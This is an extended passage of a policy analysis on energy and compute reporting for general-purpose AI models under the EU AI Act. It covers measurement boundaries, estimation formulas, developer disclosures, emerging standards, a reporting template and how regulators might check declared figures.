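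The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. She asked the Commission to respond to the specific concerns about energy reporting and to explain why it thought it couldn't assess individual parts of the Code. She wanted a first meeting by 20 March.

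She also asked how the Commission would decide whether to approve the Code through an implementing act, which would give it "general validity" across the EU. Lagodinsky had suggested approval so that the rules would apply uniformly. Approval would help with energy reporting only if someone corrected the Code first. Otherwise, it would extend the disputed exemption to companies that never signed the Code.

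Anjinho closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026), she encouraged the Commission to meet the Act's objectives on energy data. The Ombudsman can't give the Commission orders, so closing the inquiry didn't in itself change the Code or settle how a court would read Annex XI.

### Three ways to make the figures comparable

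The Commission's strongest tool is a delegated act, a binding measure that fills in details the law leaves open. Article 53(5) lets it set methods for measuring and calculating both training compute and energy, to produce "comparable and verifiable documentation". These methods would bind every provider that must document energy, whether or not it had signed the Code. Parliament or the member states could block the act, normally within three months.

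AI Office officials said in late 2024 that they intended to use this power. Kroet's *EU Commission aims to regulate environmental impact of AI through delegated act* quotes Kilian Gross, a head of unit at the Office: "Once we have the methodology, we can put this in a delegated act". His colleague Laura Jugel said the Office was starting by asking providers to track the energy used in training. Another official, Irina Orssich, recalled that legislators had discussed AI's energy use during the negotiations but that "it was hardly possible to measure it".

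That explanation is only partly convincing. Measuring the effect of all AI on energy demand is hard, but measuring the electricity one company's servers use during one training run is much easier. Agreeing on what to include is harder, but the Commission can decide that through a delegated act, which it hasn't yet adopted.

The second tool is a technical standard. Article 40(2) requires the Commission to ask Europe's standards bodies for work on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models and on reducing high-risk AI systems' use of resources. The SDIA, an alliance that campaigns for sustainable digital infrastructure, notes that the Commission sent a standardisation request in May 2023, many months before the Act was final. The energy standards are not yet available, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Energy and resource efficiency*, so the detailed documentation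 requirements remain undefined.

Standards take a long time partly because companies help to write them, but their involvement also makes the standards more likely to work in a real data centre. A harmonised standard would also carry a presumption of compliance, which the Code lacks. As adopted in 2024, the Act gives the Commission until August 2028 to report on progress with these standards and consider whether binding measures are needed.

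Guidance would be the quickest option. The Commission has already published guidelines on counting training compute, and it could add a page on which runs to include in the energy figure and how to convert compute into electricity. Providers could ignore this guidance, but they would have to explain their different method to the Commission. The Commission could publish interim guidance now and replace it when a better method is ready.

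The Commission has instead ordered a study of how to measure and promote energy-efficient, low-emission AI, and in April 2026 it opened a consultation to inform the study. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) gives 15 May as the closing date. The Commission wanted answers from companies of every size that develop or deploy AI, and from their suppliers, according to Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU*. It asked how easily they could get the data needed to assess energy use, and which indicators of AI performance would be suitable. Performance indicators matter because an efficiency figure has to divide energy by some measure of what the model does, and a model that uses little electricity may simply do less.

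The questionnaire was anonymous, and the AI Office promised to publish only a summary based on aggregated data. That probably encourages frank answers, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the companies that find measurement difficult are small firms renting a few servers or the largest developers.

The study may also lead to an energy and emissions label for AI. *AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight* (Jones, 2026) reports that the EU was consulting on a rating scheme for data centres at about the same time. A label is useful only if buyers can see it, but the delegated-act power in Article 53(5) concerns documentation that providers may keep private. A compulsory label would therefore probably need another legal basis. A voluntary label wouldn't need one, but the least efficient providers would have little reason to apply for it.

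### Does the duty cover use as well as training?

Training happens once, but a popular model may answer questions for years. If training took 50,000 MWh and the model then answered a billion questions a day at 0.3 watt-hours each, it would use 300 MWh a day on answers and exceed the energy used for training in less than six months.

Ebert and colleagues read Annex XI as limiting the reporting duty to a model's development, and they consider this a significant gap. A companion paper, *AI, Climate, and Transparency*, makes the same criticism and adds that the Act provides no standard reporting method. Both papers propose a way to bring inference, the use of a trained model, back within the Act.

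Providers must give the authorities, and the firms that build on a model, the information needed to integrate it into a product. Annex XI mentions "infrastructure" in this context. A firm that plans to run a model needs to know how much computing power to buy, so Ebert and colleagues think the provider should have to disclose the resources needed for inference. Anyone with that information could then estimate the energy per answer. Estimating the total would also require the number of answers the model gives, which they want the businesses that deploy it to disclose, perhaps as a monthly aggregate.

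The first step is plausible for a model that customers run on their own machines, but much less so for one they reach through a programming interface. A travel agency that pays OpenAI for each token doesn't need to know what hardware produces the tokens to integrate the model. Many of the models that customers run themselves are open-source and therefore mostly exempt. The reading would still cover models whose parameters are public but whose licences are too restrictive to count as open-source.

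The Act's rules on model providers do not require a deployer to count its requests and report the number, so the last step Ebert and colleagues propose would be a new duty.

A more direct argument that the energy item is not limited to training comes from its wording. Annex XI requires providers to report the computational resources "used to train the model" but the energy consumption "of the model", with no mention of training. If legislators had wanted to limit both items to training, they could have used the same words twice. Ebert and colleagues might answer that the list describes "the process for the development", but the sentence introducing the list also covers the elements of the model, and the first item, the means of integrating the model into other systems, has nothing to do with how the model was developed.

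The best evidence against this reading is the rule on estimates. It allows a provider to work out energy from the "computational resources used", which most naturally refers to the training resources in the previous item. The reading is also hard to apply in practice, because a provider must have its documentation ready when it releases a model, before anyone knows how much the public will use it. The provider could add the figure later, since it has to keep the documentation up to date, but it may have no way of knowing how often other companies run their copies.

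The text seems to support a modest version of the wider reading, in which a provider documents how much energy a typical task uses, but not total use. The Code's form comes close to this by putting computation for inference in its section on energy. The Commission's study goes further and covers the whole life cycle, including operational use, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. MLex describes the law as requiring disclosure of energy for "training and operations", though those words aren't in the annex. None of this binds a court, and a provider fined for omitting inference would have a reasonable defence.

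The Commission could remove the doubt by amending Annex XI, which Article 53(6) lets it do by delegated act in light of technological developments. The growth of models that use far more computation per answer than their predecessors seems to qualify as such a development.

### Should the public see the figures?

*AI, Climate, and Transparency* argues for public access to energy data so that providers compete on energy use and customers can consider it. Ebert and colleagues add that secrecy weakens public oversight. Currently, a city council choosing between two models can't tell from the mandatory documentation which took more energy to train, and a researcher can't check whether a company's sustainability report matches what it would tell the AI Office.

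Companies have reason to keep their energy figures confidential. A competitor that knows roughly which chips a developer used can estimate training compute from the energy consumed, and from that guess at the model's size or the amount of data. Publishing exact energy figures would therefore partly undo the Code's limits on who sees training compute.

The public could receive energy figures in broad bands, much as national authorities receive figures for training compute. A competitor would learn little from a band of 10,000 to 100,000 MWh that it couldn't already guess. But such a broad band would also do little to help customers judge which of two similar models is more efficient, so this compromise would serve public debate about AI's total energy demand better than it would serve buyers.

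The other objection is cost. Revolve's *Energy Costs Remain Out of Sight in the AI Act* describes the concern that sustainability requirements could slow innovation and burden small providers. It also describes the view that energy rules belong in separate laws, such as the EU's planned package on data centres. Jugel mentioned high costs for companies when explaining why the Office wanted a common method.

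The largest developers can probably produce their training energy figure at trivial cost. Ebert and colleagues assume that the data centres these developers use already track electricity closely because it is so expensive. In 2024, Ebert and colleagues worried that even minimal fine-tuning might turn a company into a provider, but the Commission's one-third cutoff for modified models has since removed that worry for nearly all small firms.

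The suggestion to leave energy to data-centre law is stronger, since it is easier to meter a building's electricity use than a model's. But a data centre may serve hundreds of customers, so its total doesn't show how much electricity went into a particular model. Many models on the EU market also come from data centres outside the EU.

Published figures would be more useful once providers use a common method. Until then, a company that counted every failed training run would look worse than a less careful rival that reported only the final one. This is a good reason to settle the method before requiring publication, but a weak reason to keep the figures secret indefinitely, particularly as the Commission controls how soon a method is ready. In the meantime, the Commission could publish a total for all providers, if enough of them contributed that no single company's figure could be worked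 out.

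## How should the energy of a training run be measured?

Because EU law doesn't settle which computing to count or where to measure the electricity, honest providers can report very different energy figures for the same model. These choices can change the figure far more than an inaccurate meter would, so a common method has to start by defining what counts as part of the training run.

### Which computing counts

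Olmo 3 is a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit. The family has a smaller model with 7 billion parameters and a larger one with 32 billion. Each comes in an ordinary version and a reasoning version, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, published an unusually full account of the family's energy use, from which one can calculate several totals in gigawatt-hours (GWh, or 1,000 MWh):

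| Computing counted | Energy, including cooling |
|---|---|
| Pre-training of the larger model | 1.42 GWh |
| Plus the later stages that its two versions share | 1.51 GWh |
| Plus the training specific to the reasoning version | 1.61 GWh |
| Final runs for all four models | 1.95 GWh |
| Plus trial and failed runs | about 10.3 GWh |
| Plus synthetic training data | 12.3 GWh |

Morrison and colleagues report the trial runs as carbon emissions, converted to energy in the table at their rate of 0.332 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. A provider could defend any of the first three rows as the training energy of the larger reasoning model. The last three rows cover all four models, so a provider would need a way to divide the energy among them to get a figure for one model.

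Pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, is usually the largest single run and the one developers report most often. For Olmo 3's larger reasoning model, the later stages added only 13%. They could add much more at companies that rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The larger model's reasoning version took 17 times as much energy to train as its ordinary version after the stages they share, and generating the attempts used 87% of that energy. The Commission already counts fine-tuning towards training compute, so leaving it out of the energy figure would be odd.

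Trial and failed runs are harder to account for. They took 82% of Olmo 3's chip-hours, not counting data generation, and Olmo 3 doesn't seem unusual. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate from financial disclosures that final runs account for 10–23% of research computing at three major AI companies. But an experiment may inform several later models, or none. The Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Standardization for AI Environmental Sustainability* (2026), from a group led by France's environment ministry, accepts that the energy of failed and incomplete runs is hard to attribute to a particular system.

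Developers should report the energy used by failed experiments on a separate line, as a total for the project. If the main energy figure included these experiments, it would no longer match the Commission's compute count, which leaves them out, and a developer that tested carefully before a large run would look wasteful. But if nobody reported them, most of the electricity could go unreported. Work that a company repeats because its final run crashed belongs in the main figure, since it is part of producing that model. A meter records the energy used for this work automatically, but an estimate based on the model's compute can easily miss it.

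The energy figure should probably also include the energy used to generate synthetic data that a provider keeps private, since the Commission's compute count includes the compute used to generate it. Generating synthetic data for Olmo 3 took about 2 GWh, slightly more than the final runs of all four models, and was done on another supercomputer with different chips. A provider that buys synthetic data from another company may be unable to find out how much energy was used, but it can still state how much text it bought and which model wrote it.

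Many models also start from an earlier one. Apertus 1.5, the latest model family from the Swiss public project, continues the training of Apertus 1.0. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the logged production runs for the new models used about 1.1 GWh, while pre-training the original models used about 5 GWh. A provider could honestly report either 1.1 GWh or about 6 GWh for the new models, depending on whether it counts the original pre-training.

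One could also divide the earlier model's energy among its descendants. ETSI's *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026) recommends doing so according to the number of derived models and how much people are likely to use them. That may suit a study of a finished product, but a provider has to complete its documentation at release, when it can only guess at either number. The result would also change with each new derived model. The ordinary version of Olmo 3's larger model used about 6 MWh of its own, or 763 MWh counting half the shared base and 1,520 MWh counting all of it. If the developers released a third version, the ordinary version's share of the base would fall from half to a third, although the energy used to train the base would be the same.

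A simpler rule would be to name the earlier model and report its energy in full on a separate line. Anyone adding up the energy of several models could then see the overlap and count the earlier model only once.

### Where to measure

Electricity enters a data centre, passes through backup power systems and distribution units, and reaches the servers that hold the chips. What a reading includes depends on where along this route someone takes it:

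- **Chip:** built-in sensors give a reading with little effort, but leave out the ordinary processors, memory, fans and power supplies in the same server.
- **Server:** a meter on the server's power supply includes all of those.
- **Cluster:** meters further up can also include the network switches and storage that the servers share.
- **Facility:** the total adds cooling and the losses in power equipment.

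A server draws much more power than its chips alone. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) studied servers with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Even under heavy training loads, these servers drew on average no more than 76% of their rated 10.2 kW, or about 7.75 kW. The eight chips are rated at 700 watts each, 5.6 kW in total, so more than a quarter of the power must have gone to the rest of the server.

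The electricity a training run uses also depends on the data centre building. Ebert and colleagues give a worldwide average PUE of 1.58 for 2023. A data centre with that PUE uses about 32% more electricity than one with a PUE of 1.2 for the same computing.

Ebert and colleagues recommend measuring energy at the "cumulative server level". The provider adds up the energy used by every server that worked on the model and reports the data centre's PUE separately. The server total mostly reflects decisions about the model, such as its size and how well the software uses the chips, while PUE reflects the building. A single combined figure would not show whether inefficiency came from the training or the building.

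This separation is imperfect because fans inside a server count as computing equipment, while pumps that circulate cooling water through the building count towards PUE. If a company replaces fans with liquid cooling, its server figure can fall even though the model hasn't changed. The facility total doesn't have this problem, so providers should report it as well.

The larger obstacle is that many data centres can't yet produce the server figure. In a 2023 industry survey cited by Ebert and colleagues, 66% could track power at least per rack, but only about a third could do so per server. EU rules require data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to measure that equipment's energy use, but they allow a reading at the backup power system, which may serve many customers. Most training happens in such shared facilities, according to the Coalition for Sustainable AI.

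A company that fills whole racks for weeks can use the rack meters, but one that rents a few servers will often have to use a share of a larger reading, allocated by chip-hours. Despite these limits, the proposal seems the best default because it covers nearly all the electricity that depends on the model, and the largest developers' data centres probably collect the data already.

### The two formulas

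With meters, the calculation is short:

facility energy = PUE × (energy of server 1 + energy of server 2 + …)

The energy each server uses is its meter reading at the end of the run minus the reading at the start. If a run uses several data centres, the provider should calculate the energy for each one separately and add the results, because their PUEs differ.

Without meters, a provider can start from the training compute:

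facility energy = compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation) × power per chip × PUE

Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for presumed systemic risk. It uses H100 chips, which peak at 989 trillion operations a second, and achieves 40% of that speed. Each chip and its share of the server together draw 1.2 kW, and the PUE is 1.2.

1. At 40% utilisation, each chip performs about 396 trillion operations a second.
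2. Dividing 10^25 by that speed gives about 25 billion chip-seconds, or 7.0 million chip-hours. That is about two weeks' work for 20,000 chips.
3. At 1.2 kW per chip, the servers use 8.4 GWh.
4. Multiplying by the PUE gives 10.1 GWh for the facility.

The company could report either 8.4 or 10.1 GWh without making an error, so it has to say where it measured.

The result is also sensitive to the assumptions. At 30% utilisation the facility would use 13.5 GWh, and at 50% it would use 8.1 GWh. If power per chip were 0.97 kW, the highest average that Newkirk and colleagues found, the original estimate of 10.1 GWh would fall to 8.2 GWh. If only the PUE were changed, to the worldwide average, the original estimate would rise to 13.3 GWh. Combining 30% utilisation with the worldwide average PUE gives 17.8 GWh, while combining 50% utilisation with 0.97 kW per chip gives 6.5 GWh.

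The range for utilisation is probably a little too wide, because the formula treats power and utilisation as independent, when in fact a chip that spends more time waiting also draws less power. Morrison and colleagues give an extreme example from reinforcement learning. The chips that updated the model sat idle about three-quarters of the time and drew 130–220 watts, while those generating the model's attempts drew about 600 watts. For this kind of training, a single figure for power per chip can be badly wrong, so the provider should estimate the two groups separately.

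The peak speed has to match the number format used in training. An H100's peak is 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and roughly double that with 8-bit numbers. A provider that mixed up the two could halve or double its estimate.

Providers can avoid the uncertainty about utilisation by starting from chip-hours. They then need only the power per chip and the PUE. *Mapping the Schedule x Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training* (2026) does this for a set of small experiments. It multiplies 2,020 H100-hours by 0.6 kW, adds 30% for the rest of the server, applies a PUE of 1.08 and gets 1.7 MWh.

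Morrison and colleagues add 74% to the chips' power, instead of 30%, to cover the rest of the server and other computing equipment. For the 7.0 million chip-hours in the example above, with chips at 0.6 kW and a PUE of 1.2, the total is 6.6 GWh with 30% and 8.8 GWh with 74%. Both papers state their assumptions, so a reader can substitute one percentage for the other, which would be impossible if they gave only a total.

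### How accurate are meters and estimates?

Several experiments have compared software estimates with readings from physical meters. Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, plugged a workstation into a basic energy meter and ran 50 image and language models. Estimates that assumed constant power were wrong by up to 40% in either direction. Estimates from CodeCarbon, a popular program that reads the sensors built into processors, were consistently 20–30% too low.

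These errors may not carry over to large training runs. Fischer tested only one machine, running models that were already trained. The constant estimate also assumed 300 watts for a graphics card that Nvidia rates at 450, so part of its error came from that low figure.

Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, tested CodeCarbon under conditions closer to real training. They trained small image-recognition models on a server with four H100 chips and measured its power use with a laboratory meter. CodeCarbon's estimate was about 10% off, and the error was that small partly by luck. The program assumed that the server's memory drew 750 watts when it drew 12, which offset much of the power used by equipment that the program didn't measure. Measuring the server's background load beforehand reduced the largest error to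 6.6%.

The chips' own sensors followed the meter closely over whole training runs, with a correlation of 0.99, but they read low. A sensor that always reads 10% low can still have a nearly perfect correlation. After Kocher and colleagues subtracted the rest of the server's consumption from the meter's readings, the sensors typically missed about 12% of the energy with one chip in use and 9% with four. One of Nvidia's tools also took so few readings during some stretches of training that its figures for short periods were unreliable, although the errors largely averaged out over a full run.

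Newkirk and colleagues found that estimates based on a server's rated power were off by 27–37%, compared with 11.4% for a model they had calibrated with measurements. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured a peak draw of about 8.4 kW on an eight-chip server rated at 10.2 kW. They also found that processing images in larger batches cut the energy of one training task by a factor of four without any change to the model's design. Knowing a model's architecture and hardware is therefore not enough to work out its training energy.

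For providers without meters, Ebert and colleagues suggest an upper limit of chip-hours multiplied by the manufacturer's peak power. This works only with the peak power of the whole server. The H100 chip itself is rated at 700 watts, but a busy server can average about 970 watts per chip, so using the chip's rating would give too low a figure. Using the server's rating would usually give too high a figure, so a company that wants a lower one has a reason to install meters. Ebert and colleagues would also accept other assumptions if the provider can justify them, and a power figure measured on the same type of server seems an obvious choice.

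A meter at the server is the best option. Calibrated software can be accurate to within about 10%, which is good enough for most purposes if the provider discloses this. A 10% error in measuring the energy of Olmo 3's final runs would be 0.2 GWh, whereas leaving out its trial and failed runs would omit more than 8 GWh.

### What developers have disclosed

Recent disclosures are hard to compare because they differ in what they count. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) covers a French model trained on a public supercomputer. The G7's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (2026) describes a similar assessment by Mistral AI.

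| Model | What the developers or researchers disclosed | What it covers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 1.95 GWh for final runs, 12.3 GWh in total | All stages; the total adds trials, failed runs and synthetic data | Chip power × 1.74 × PUE of 1.2 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 1.1 GWh for logged production runs | Excludes post-training, evaluation, trials and idle time | Chip-hours × an assumed 560 watts, with no PUE |
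| Apertus 1.5 | About 5 GWh for the whole project | All allocated chip-hours, but not idle time or related projects | The same |
| Lucie 7B | 574,564 H100-hours | About three months of pre-training; the team prepared the text beforehand on other processors | Chip-hours |
| Mistral Large 2 | Greenhouse gas emissions, water and materials | Training and use | Life-cycle assessment |

The energy figure for the pre-training and shared later stages of Olmo 3's larger model is about 1.35 kWh per chip-hour, compared with 0.56 for Apertus 1.5. Some of this gap could be real, because the two projects used different hardware and cooling. But the Apertus figure covers only the module that holds the chip, while the Olmo figure also includes the rest of the servers, other computing equipment and the building. A ranking of the published totals would therefore partly reflect how much energy use each developer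 left out.

Chip-hours allow a rough estimate of energy use when no energy figure is available. At 0.97 kW per chip, Lucie's pre-training would have used very roughly 0.56 GWh at the servers. Emissions alone are a weaker guide to electricity use, because they also depend on how a country generates its power.

Commercial developers have generally disclosed less. According to Morrison and colleagues, Meta's reports on its Llama models gave electricity use for the final runs but assumed that the chips drew full power throughout. The G7 overview also lists a detailed account from Google, but that account covers the energy used to answer users, not to train models.

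### What the standards settle

Standards bodies have begun to write common rules, but none has yet produced complete ones for Annex XI. ISO/IEC's *Environmental sustainability aspects of AI systems* (TR 20226, 2025) surveys possible measures without prescribing a calculation. The most complete method is L.1801, which ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency, approved on 6 February. ETSI sent guidelines with the same technical content to its members for a vote in April.

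Two further standards are being developed. IEEE's *Standard for Measurement of Environmental Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (P7100) should include a way to separate AI from other computing, which would help in shared data centres. The draft *prEN 18287 AI Requirements and guidance for the environmental impact evaluation*, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is meant to provide a harmonised calculation method and reporting guidelines.

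The Green Software Foundation, an industry group, has a measure called Software Carbon Intensity for AI. Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) gives the formula:

score = (energy × carbon intensity of the electricity + emissions from making the hardware) ÷ units of work

For training, the unit can be a single operation, a token of training data or a parameter.

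| Standard | Scope | Main measure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 20226 | An AI system's life cycle | None prescribed | Technical report, published July 2025 |
| ITU-T L.1801 and ETSI ES 204 135 | Full life cycle, including hardware | Climate impact, with energy in kWh as an input | ITU version approved February 2026; ETSI version a final draft in April |
| IEEE P7100 | Training and use | Energy in kWh, water, emissions, materials and computing efficiency | In development since June 2024 |
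| prEN 18287 | Full life cycle | Environmental impact | Draft, planned for 2026 |
| Software Carbon Intensity for AI | Separate boundaries for providers and users | Carbon per unit of work | Ratified by the Green Software Foundation |

L.1801 and its ETSI equivalent are the most useful of these for the AI Office today. They require practitioners to collect energy measurements where available, and to report training separately from use and initial training separately from later retraining. The last rule exists because a company can measure a training run that has finished but can only estimate future ones.

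The ETSI text is less clear about trial runs. It counts early research, proofs of concept and the choice of algorithms, which suggests that experiments belong in the assessment, but it has no specific rule for failed ones. It lets practitioners omit minor processes, though trial and failed runs could hardly count as minor when they take four-fifths of the computing, as they did for Olmo 3.

The Green Software Foundation's score measures carbon emissions per operation, while Annex XI asks for energy consumption. By the foundation's figures for carbon intensity, the 10.1 GWh in the worked example would produce about 200 tonnes of carbon dioxide in Sweden and 7,000 in Poland. That difference matters for the climate, but it means a run could score well while using a lot of electricity. Because the score is divided by the number of operations, a company that doubled the size of its run at the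 same efficiency would also keep its score while using twice the energy. The foundation acknowledges that companies report their own scores without independent verification, and that energy in kWh is simpler to measure and check. A provider could use the energy part of the method for its EU documentation and treat the carbon score as an extra.

None of these is a harmonised standard yet, so following one doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. In the meantime, the Commission could use suitable rules from them in its own guidance.

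### A template for reporting

The template below combines the Code's Model Documentation Form, the ETSI guidelines, the proposals by Ebert and colleagues, and the accounts published for Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5. No regulator or standards body has adopted it. It would add little work for a company that keeps job records and meter readings. Some fields, such as the number of chips and their utilisation, are commercially sensitive, so a provider might give them to the AI Office and publish only the totals.

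| Field | What to enter | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Name, version and release date | Use one form per model, and list other models that share the same base |
| 2. Final training | Energy of each stage, from pre-training to reinforcement learning | Include work repeated after crashes; report retraining after release separately |
| 3. Trial and failed runs | Total energy for the project | Keep this out of the main figure, and say which models the experiments served |
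| 4. Synthetic data | Energy used to generate it | If another company supplied the data, give the amount of text and the model that wrote it |
| 5. Earlier models | Name and full training energy of any model reused | Don't divide the figure among descendants; write "unknown" if its developer hasn't published one |
| 6. Hardware and sites | Chip type, number of chips, chip-hours, dates and data centres | State whether the chip-hours include time when reserved chips were idle |
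| 7. Server energy | Total in MWh for all servers used | Say where the meters were and whether the total includes network switches and storage |
| 8. PUE | A value for each data centre | Give the period it covers and its source, including for sites outside the EU |
| 9. Facility energy | Server energy × PUE, added up over all sites | Use the same boundary for every stage |
| 10. Method | Share of the total from meters, from software and from estimates | Prefer server meters; for software, describe any calibration |
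| 11. Assumptions | Compute, peak speed, number format, utilisation and power per chip | Needed only for the estimated part; use power measured on similar servers where possible |
| 12. Uncertainty and gaps | A low and a high figure, plus any missing information | Name the assumption that matters most, and record what the provider asked its suppliers and how they replied |

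## Can a declared energy or compute figure be checked from outside?

Training compute and energy are probably the easiest figures in a provider's documentation to check without access to the model. A chip can perform only so many operations a second and draws a fairly predictable amount of power, so compute, energy, the number of chips and the training time constrain one another. A provider that misstates one of them has to change the others to match. Other companies also keep records of some of these quantities for purposes such as billing, while hardly any comparable checks exist for safety test results.

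### Two ways to estimate training compute

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts on how to measure training compute and verify what providers declare. The study describes two methods. It doesn't represent the Commission's position, but the Commission's guidelines accept both methods, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

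The hardware method starts from the chips:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Hardware utilisation is usually between 20% and 60% for language models, so an outsider who knows everything else can still get the compute estimate wrong by a factor of three.

The parameter method starts from the model's design and uses the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token:

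compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Running a token through the model takes about two of the six operations, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes the other four.

Suppose a provider's documentation describes a model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Then 6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion is 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the 10^25 threshold for presumed systemic risk. On H100 chips, with the earlier assumptions of 40% utilisation, 1.2 kW per chip and a PUE of 1.2, that figure implies several others:

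| Quantity | Value for this run | Who else may have a record |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 12.6 million | The cloud company, if the provider rents |
| Chips and time | For example, 6,000 chips for 88 days | The cloud company or the chip seller |
| Facility energy | 18 GWh | The data-centre operator and its electricity supplier |
| Average power | 8.6 MW | The grid operator |

If this provider claimed to have used only 1,000 chips, the run would have had to last about 17 months. Large training runs usually take two to four months, so the Office would have good reason to doubt the claim.

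The parameter method can seriously overestimate compute if it includes inactive parameters. Models known as mixtures of experts use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count. If the model in the example used 20 billion of its 200 billion parameters at a time, its compute would be 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the threshold. The formula also omits some of the extra computation that long texts require, but this usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

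The two methods agree less closely with each other. In a comparison of 23 estimates, they differed by a factor of about 1.4, and Erben and colleagues cite earlier work that puts the maximum at about two. Two careful estimates of the same run could therefore differ by more than the Commission's 30% margin of error.

Erben and colleagues want providers to report both estimates and take their harmonic mean, an average weighted towards the lower number. Near the threshold, the choice of average could decide which side a model falls on. For estimates of 0.7 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^25, the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10^25, but the harmonic mean is 0.93 × 10^25. Finding out why the estimates differ would be better than averaging them.

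Close agreement between the two estimates isn't always reassuring either. To calculate utilisation, companies usually work out the chips' speed from the model's size and the number of tokens processed per second. The hardware formula then contains the parameter formula, so the two estimates will match even if the provider has misstated the model's size. The Office should therefore ask for chip-hours and calculate the implied utilisation. If a provider declared 5 × 10^24 FLOP and 12.6 million H100-hours, its utilisation would be only 11%, and the compute figure would probably be incomplete.

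### A declaration that doesn't add up

Suppose another provider declares 30 GWh of training energy and 5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, which is half the systemic-risk threshold. On the same assumptions, 10^25 FLOP takes about 10 GWh, so 30 GWh would normally be enough for about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the declared compute.

The gap remains under less favourable assumptions. At 30% utilisation and the worldwide average PUE, 10^25 FLOP takes 17.8 GWh, so the declared energy is still enough for 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the compute the provider declared.

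There are several innocent explanations:

- The energy figure includes trial and failed runs, which the compute count leaves out. For Olmo 3, these runs raised the total about fivefold, so they could account for most of a sixfold gap.
- The energy figure covers a whole family of models and the compute figure covers only one.
- The provider used older chips. Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, performs a little over half as many operations for the same electricity.
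- The chips spent much of their time waiting, as they often do in reinforcement learning, or sat idle while the provider had them reserved.
- Someone entered the energy of the whole data centre or put a decimal point in the wrong place.

The troubling explanation is that the provider really used about 3 × 10^25 FLOP and left most of it out, which would let it avoid the stricter duties. It need not have lied. The provider may, for example, have used the extra electricity to generate synthetic training data that it keeps private. That would explain the gap, but under the Commission's guidelines this compute counts towards the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving it out, because a company can store such data and use it to train other models. A provider that followed their advice instead of the guidelines would understate its total.

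Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold between compute estimates as evidence of non-compliance. A sixfold gap wouldn't qualify, although in this case it could hide a model well above the threshold. Tenfold may be a sensible standard for an accusation, but honest estimates normally agree within a factor of two, so the Office should start asking questions much sooner. It could send something like this:

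> List the training runs, experiments and data-generation jobs that make up the 30 GWh, with the dates, site, chip type, number of chips, chip-hours and energy for each. Which of them did you count towards the 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and why did you leave out the others?

If the provider lists hundreds of short jobs on a few chips each, they were probably experiments. A single job that kept thousands of chips busy for weeks looks much more like a training run. The provider could group the small jobs, and the Office wouldn't need a log from every chip. Such logs would be unwieldy, because some hardware fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips.

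A declared energy figure can be too low to be physically possible. On H100s using 16-bit numbers, 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 3.5 GWh for the chips alone, even if they run at peak speed throughout, so a declaration of 2 GWh for such a run would contain an error. An unusually high figure is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove an error, since the provider may have wasted electricity.

The Office could run these checks on every model if providers had to report the necessary inputs. According to Jones, in its study of AI energy use the Commission is considering most of these inputs, including FLOP, number format, power draw, chip models, location and data-centre overheads.

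But a provider willing to lie about everything could declare consistent but false figures, such as 5 × 10^24 FLOP, 5 GWh and a matching number of chips. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing a provider's own figures can't reliably detect fraud. To detect it reliably, the Office needs records that the provider didn't write.

### What cloud companies know

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which know much about how customers use them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that these companies help regulators by keeping records and verifying customers' identities, much as banks help to prevent money laundering. They also want cloud companies, in some cases, to cut off customers that break the rules, which goes well beyond checking a figure.

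Cloud companies already have billing records and basic technical data about their hardware, which can confirm who rented the chips, how many, of what type and for how long. These records and data can often also show the kind of work. For example, a customer that keeps thousands of chips on a fast shared network for weeks is probably training a large model. Without access to the customer's code and data, however, the cloud company can't tell what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test.

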